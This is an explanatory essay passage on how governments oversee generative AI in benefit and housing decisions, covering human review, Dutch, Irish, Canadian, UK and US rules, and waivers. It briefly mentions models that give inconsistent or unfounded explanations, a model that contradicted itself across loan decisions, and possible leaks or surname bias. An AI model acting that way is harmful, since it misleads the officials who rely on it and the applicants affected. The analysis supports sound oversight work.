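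Even when the evidence in each case is good, an authority may have chosen unfairly whom to investigate. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit recipients, 30 of whom break the rules. If investigators check 200 people at random in the first district and 20 in the second, they will find about six offenders in the first and probably one or none in the second. Everyone they penalise may receive a letter with sound reasons. But people in the first district are ten times as likely to be investigated, and the results will seem to confirm that fraud is concentrated there. A court could discover this only by seeing how the authority chose whom to check.

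### When review becomes a signature

The grants case is a fairly clear example of a failed review. McDonald raised sensible objections, but Fox and Cavanaugh could ignore them, so his review had no effect on the outcome. An official at the housing office would be in a similar position if she needed a supervisor's permission to change the refusal and her software would otherwise send it out.

McDonald also did not know that a chatbot had written the column of explanations he saw, using descriptions a few lines long. If he had known, he might have asked for the grant applications. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel. An official who reviews a model's draft should at least know that a model wrote it and which documents the model received.

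Comparing the number of decisions with the time available can show, before anyone testifies, whether officials had time to read each file. DOGE's lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel. At half an hour per application, reading them all would take about 740 hours, or nine weeks for two people working full time. Only three weeks passed between the first meeting at the agency and the notices. A housing office can do the same calculation. If two officials each work 160 hours a month and handle 1,000 drafts a month, they have about 19 minutes per file, including the letter. That may be enough for a simple income check, but not for a disputed household with contradictory documents.

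A low rate of disagreement with the model does not by itself show whether anyone reviewed its output, as with the SCHUFA score. The low rate was much more telling in the grants case, because many of the explanations made so little sense that anyone who read them attentively would have rejected at least a few. If a court finds a low rate at the housing office, it should therefore also look at a sample of the drafts. If officials signed drafts that counted the wrong person's wages or cited last year's limit, they were not really reviewing them.

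A court can also question the official, which is more useful than questioning a model. McDonald insisted that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why the government had kept a grant for entries in an encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling seemingly similar ones. Partly for this reason, the judge gave his claim little weight. Marta's lawyer could ask the official why she counted the brother's wages and how she checked his address. An official who had worked through the file could probably answer from her notes, even months later.

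## Government rules that keep generative AI out of some decisions

A court can examine Marta's refusal only after the housing office has issued it. Governments can step in earlier by deciding which AI tools officials may use, and for what. The strictest early rules dealt with chatbots that staff used without a contract. The Netherlands and Ireland have since moved from prohibiting use by default towards allowing it with conditions.

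### The Dutch default and its replacement

The Dutch interior ministry provisionally told parliament that central government organisations could not "in principle" use tools such as ChatGPT, Bard and Midjourney where this risked breaking the law (BZK, 2023). The rule covered tools that anyone can use on the supplier's standard terms. The ministry reasoned that without a contract, the government can't control what the supplier does with prompts or get guarantees about where the training data came from.

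The letter did not name anyone who could waive the rule. The rule stopped applying only if the supplier and the user could both show that they followed the law. Any use of generative AI, with or without a contract, also needed a risk assessment, which went to the organisation's chief information officer and data protection officer for advice. The ministry stressed that this was not an outright ban.

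Erasure was one of the stated grounds. The ministry's legal advisers had objected that people's ability to see, delete or correct their data was "very limited" at the time. They did not list explanation among their objections. The letter covered it only indirectly, by also requiring organisations to follow the general principles of good administration, which in Dutch law include a duty to give reasons.

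The ministry replaced this position in April 2025. BZK's *Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI* allows public bodies at every level to buy, build or use generative AI if they state its purpose, assess the risks, follow the law and make agreements with the supplier. They should ask whether a less intrusive alternative exists and whether they could stop quickly if something went wrong. They still may not use tools on consumer terms. According to Security Management's *Overheid stelt nieuwe spelregels op voor gebruik generatieve AI*, officials now have more room to use generative AI for purposes such as faster permit applications and more efficient decisions. Public bodies had until the end of 2025 to comply, according to Computable, a Dutch trade publication.

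The new position still requires compliance with the GDPR but no longer lists weak erasure rights as an objection, even though deleting a text from a trained model had not become much easier. The ministry now relies on contracts, which can stop a supplier from training on the city's prompts but can't remove an old newspaper story from a trained model. The ministry also concedes that it is often hard to trace the source of a model's information in unfamiliar or specialised situations.

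### Ireland's restriction by default

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly recommended "that access is restricted by default" in its *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies* (2023), with exceptions only for an approved business case. It told each department to judge its own needs and risks. The centre worried mainly about false answers and about leaks, since suppliers would see the prompts and almost certainly train later models on them. It left human oversight and transparency to other guidance. It also advised staff against a few uses outright, such as drafting replies to representations made to ministers.

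In October 2023 a minister told parliament that staff in the minister's department had no access to AI tools by default, so the department did not use chatbots for any of its functions (Oireachtas, 2023).

In May 2025 the government published broader guidelines, which repeated the default almost word for word. RTÉ's *Government publishes new AI guidelines for public service* quotes their warning that free tools "lack suitable management and oversight". RTÉ's *What is in the Govt's AI guidelines for public service?* reports that staff could still use AI to generate drafts. IRN's *Public service Guidelines on the use of AI* (2025) quotes their advice that "the starting option should be do nothing". The guidelines present this as normal for any business case, rather than as caution about rights, and add that early adopters tend to pay more.

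The tone had changed by June 2026, when NCSC's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) set out "to enable innovation rather than constrain it". Its advisory guidelines recommend that officials be able to question the rationale for an output "to a level proportionate to the decision's impact". This standard is awkward for language models because it requires the fullest explanations for the decisions where unreliable explanations do the most harm.

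The centre warns that data can remain in a model's weights and wants public bodies to dispose of the weights securely when they retire a system. A public body can do this with a model it runs itself, but not with a supplier's model, which other customers will still be using.

One of its worked examples is a chatbot for a department that receives several hundred thousand enquiries a year about entitlements and applications. The chatbot informs people and directs them to the right process, but it "does not determine eligibility", a limit the designers set from the start. A second version helps caseworkers find and apply policy. That version could influence an eligibility decision without determining it, so the limit is less firm than it looks.

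### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada has guidance for everyday use of generative AI and binding rules for decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of Generative AI* (2024) describes the potential benefits for federal institutions, then the challenges and concerns. Departments can depart from the guide without permission because it isn't binding.

The 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets firmer limits. It covers systems that make or support decisions, and was last updated in June 2025, according to a presentation on the website of NAPPO, a plant protection organisation. Departments must first assess how much a system could affect people. At the two highest of four impact levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made, so explaining the model alone is not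 enough.

Canadian officials use generative AI to help with individual cases. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Canada's tax agency has built it into its programme for handling feedback about its service, where it helps employees review cases and prepare correspondence. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026) links to a public register of the AI systems in use.

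The United Kingdom came closest to ruling out generative AI on the ground that it can't be explained. The *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, from January 2024, listed uses that officials should avoid. These included letting generative AI make significant decisions on its own, and using it where officials had to explain every step of a decision, since the inner workings of a neural network may be impossible to explain. Most human judgement would also fail a literal requirement to explain every step, so the rule makes most sense for calculations that a person can check line by line.

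The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (UK Government, 2025) updated and expanded the framework. It still has a section on uses to avoid, and under it officials should ensure that "humans validate any high-risk decisions influenced by AI". Chatbots answer too fast for anyone to check, so they should be tested thoroughly beforehand and give users a way to prompt a human review. Each organisation should have a documented review process and an AI review board or similar body. Central departments must publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decisions.

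### The American order to stop

The United States has the clearest rule about switching a system off. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, mainly urges agencies to adopt AI faster. But it sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies have to

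- test the system before using it,
- assess its impact,
- monitor it,
- train its operators,
- provide human oversight,
- offer a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and
- collect feedback from users and the public.

They had a year to comply. If a use still fell short, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

None of these practices requires anyone to explain an output. An agency can test a model, monitor its error rate and offer appeals without knowing why the model recommended refusal in a particular case. The memo says only that agency policies should favour models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". It also warns that a model may reveal sensitive details of its training data. It advises agencies to write contracts that protect their data from unauthorised training, but has no rule about removing a person's data from a model.

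A system for deciding on benefits or access to public housing is presumed to be high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. Involving an official in the decision doesn't automatically exempt the system. The office running it could avoid the full set of practices for high-impact systems if an official stated in writing that the output is not really a principal basis. The agency's chief AI officer could also waive a practice for that system if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency has to publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer approves them.

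FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies handled the deadline of 3 April 2026. Almost none used a waiver. The labour department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the required details for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered nor published an update.

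Agencies exempted some systems from the rule by reclassifying them. The energy department moved two of Microsoft's Copilot tools out of the high-impact class, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. This may well have been correct, because agencies don't usually base decisions about people on an assistant for writing emails. But each agency judges for itself which systems are high-impact, and that is a weakness. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the class, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Yet such software can affect who is considered for a job, because a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the 30 it ranks first.

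Homeland Security went further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even a prohibition, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", and noted that waivers need no independent review and never expire. The National Archives, by contrast, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

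Staffing may be a bigger problem than waivers. In October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the agriculture department, said budget cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents for IT and security work, and he wanted them to have minimal privileges. But the Canadian, British and American rules all depend on human review of important decisions, and a benefits office with the same shortage would struggle to provide it.

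### The case for refusing

Of these rules, only the British list treated the lack of an explanation as a ground for refusal in itself. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor who specialises in public procurement, would be stricter than most governments. In *GenAI in the public sector*, he welcomes the Irish and Dutch defaults and doubts that public bodies should use off-the-shelf generative AI at all for work with "strict requirements of good administration and factuality". He argues that refusing by default makes an organisation assess the effects before it adopts anything. He took the Dutch wording from another ministry's guidance, and the Dutch government had already replaced it by the time he praised it.

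His point about the order of events is strong because people's rights are easier to enforce before an authority depends on the system. Suppose the housing office uses a model for two years and cuts a third of its caseworkers, and an auditor then finds that foreign surnames make refusals more likely. The office will argue that switching the model off would leave thousands of families waiting, and a court that has to weigh proportionality may agree. If the auditor had found this before the office signed the contract, acting on the finding would only have delayed the purchase.

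There are also reasons to demand more of a housing office than of a business. The office has to justify its decisions, whereas a shop can often refuse a customer without saying why. CK could try another phone company after one refused her, but Marta has nowhere else to apply for a housing benefit.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to opaque models in high-stakes decisions generally. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. She wants authorities to use models that people can read directly. One of her examples competes with COMPAS, the secret reoffending score from the Wisconsin case. It predicts a new arrest for

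- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

This is about as accurate as COMPAS. It isn't necessarily fair, since it counts a young man's age and sex against him, but he can see that it does and challenge it.

Rudin's argument works best for data that fits in a table. A landlord's letter does not fit in one, and no set of readable rules can interpret it as well as a language model can. The office could still divide the work. The model would find the figures in Marta's file, 2,050 euros for her and 260 for her brother, and cite the page for each. An official would check them, and a short program would add them up and compare the total with the limit of 2,100. The model might miss that the brother has moved out, but an official could find that error. This arrangement doesn't help where the law requires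 judgement, for example on whether a tenant had a good reason to leave her last flat.

### Whether people get an easier test

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect a double standard in which people ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. An official may sincerely misreport what swayed her, as the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did. People still accept an account of her beliefs, aims and reasons without asking to examine her brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the same kind of account should usually be enough from a machine.

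Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree, arguing in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that some situations, including some in automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. If a self-driving car fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers can't learn what to repair from an account of its "reasons".

For the housing office, the biggest difference is probably scale. If one of 20 officials is prejudiced against foreign surnames, she handles about 5 per cent of applicants, and they can appeal to someone else. A prejudice in the model affects every file, and the official who handles the appeal may be reading another draft from the same model.

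Scale favours the model in some respects, though. The office can run Marta's file through the model again with a different surname and see whether the result changes, but it can't do this with an official, who would remember the file. With enough testing, the office could know more about its model's biases than it has ever known about its staff's. Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be strange to reject a well-tested model in favour of untested officials.

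Their argument is weaker on the value of stated reasons. An official who refuses Marta because of her brother's wages has to defend that reason under questioning, and a lawyer can hold the official to that reason in the next case. A model's stated reason does not constrain its later answers in this way, as Claude Sonnet 4's contradictory loan decisions showed. Officials contradict themselves too, but an authority can correct an official by reminding her of what she wrote, and discipline her if she ignores it.

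It seems fair to hold a model to a somewhat stricter standard than an official, provided the standard requires only what an office can deliver, such as counterfactual tests and an official's own reasons. An office cannot give a complete account of the model's weights, and no official has ever given an equivalent account of their own thinking.

### What refusal costs

An office that refuses a useful tool also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Suppose Marta's office receives 1,000 applications a month and decides 800. The backlog grows by 200 a month, and some of the families waiting are entitled to money they need for rent. To keep up, officials would have to spend 20 per cent less time on each file.

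A language model might not save that much. At the conference Will covered, a US State Department official said the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week on average, or 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. With that saving, the housing office would decide about 840 applications a month, and its backlog would still grow by 160. Assessing applications is different work, so the saving might be larger. But if officials save the time by no longer reading the payslips, the office gives up the review that made the model acceptable.

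A ban also doesn't guarantee that officials won't use the technology. The Dutch ministry's survey of eight government organisations in mid-2023 found that many civil servants were already experimenting with tools such as ChatGPT. If an official pastes Marta's file into a private account, the office has no record to test and no contract that requires deletion. Sanchez-Graells acknowledges that a general prohibition is hard to enforce. The Irish centre's worked examples also include an approved writing assistant for staff, which is partly meant to draw them away from private accounts. A ban therefore needs an approved alternative for harmless work, or it may make both problems worse.

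### Four uses at the housing office

How much these arguments weigh depends on what the office does with the model:

| Use | Nobody can explain the output | The developer can't remove training data | The office can't delete its own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a leaflet | Hardly matters | Affects the choice of model | Doesn't arise |
| Summarising a case file | Matters if the official relies on the summary | Affects the choice of model | Matters |
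| Drafting a refusal letter | Matters if the official hasn't decided first | Affects the choice of model | Matters |
| Deciding a claim | Usually rules the model out | Affects the choice of model | Matters |

A translator can compare the leaflet with the original, so it doesn't matter how the model arrived at each phrase. But if the Polish version gives the income limit as 1,200 euros instead of 2,100, some families won't apply, and without a refusal they have nothing to appeal. The office should have a speaker of the language check every figure. Not using the model would be worse for people who can't read the original, unless the office can pay for enough translators. The American memo treats translation as high-impact only when it is legally binding or directly informs a decision. That would cover a translation of the landlord's letter, but probably not a leaflet.

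An AI summary of a case file is riskier than it seems, because readers cannot tell from it what was left out. If it mentions a landlord's noise complaints but not a brother's move in March, an official who reads nothing else will decide wrongly and give reasons that look sound. The office can test for such omissions by changing the surname in a set of files and comparing what the summaries leave out. It should also require officials to open the documents before refusing an application. Under those rules, officials use the summary to find their way around the file, and the case for banning summaries is weak.

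The risk of using a model to write the letter depends on whether the official decides first. If she has checked the wages and decided, she can give the model her reasons to put into plain language. She already knows those reasons, so she will notice if the model changes them. If the model both proposes the refusal and writes the letter, she starts from a finished argument, much as the officials in the humanities grants case did. Both procedures would count as "drafting correspondence" in a list of permitted uses. A rule would be more effective if it required officials to record their decision before opening the drafting tool.

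There is a strong case for not letting a generative model decide claims outright. The office can't give an official's reasons when no official made the decision, and the model's own account is too unreliable to replace them. A readable program is better at applying an income limit. Where the law requires judgement, the office would have to show that its tests and appeals protect applicants as well as an official's review would, and nobody has shown this for a language model. One compromise is to let a program approve clear cases quickly and send every possible refusal to a person. Nobody would then lose a benefit because of an output that no one can explain, but the office would still have to check that quick approvals don't go mainly to applicants with familiar surnames.

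The objection about training data applies equally to all four uses. If the developer collected the eviction story unlawfully and can't remove it from the model, that is true whether the office uses the model to translate a leaflet or to decide a claim. The European Data Protection Board expects organisations to check how a developer trained a model before they use it, even if they won't use it to make decisions. An office that bans the model only from deciding claims therefore addresses the objection about explaining outputs, but not the one about erasing training data.

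A developer could train a language model only on texts whose authors had agreed to this use, with a way to remove any of them, but its recommendations about Marta would be just as hard to explain. And a three-line scoring rule that anyone can read might come from thousands of benefit files that a company had no right to use.

The eviction story could hurt Marta most if the city puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits, as in the Irish example. The chatbot doesn't determine anyone's eligibility, so the rules on high-stakes decisions barely apply to it. But a landlord could type in her name and get an answer about her rent arrears on a page with the city's logo. The city should test for that before launch, restrict the chatbot to answers drawn from the city's own published information, and choose another model if the story still appears in its answers.
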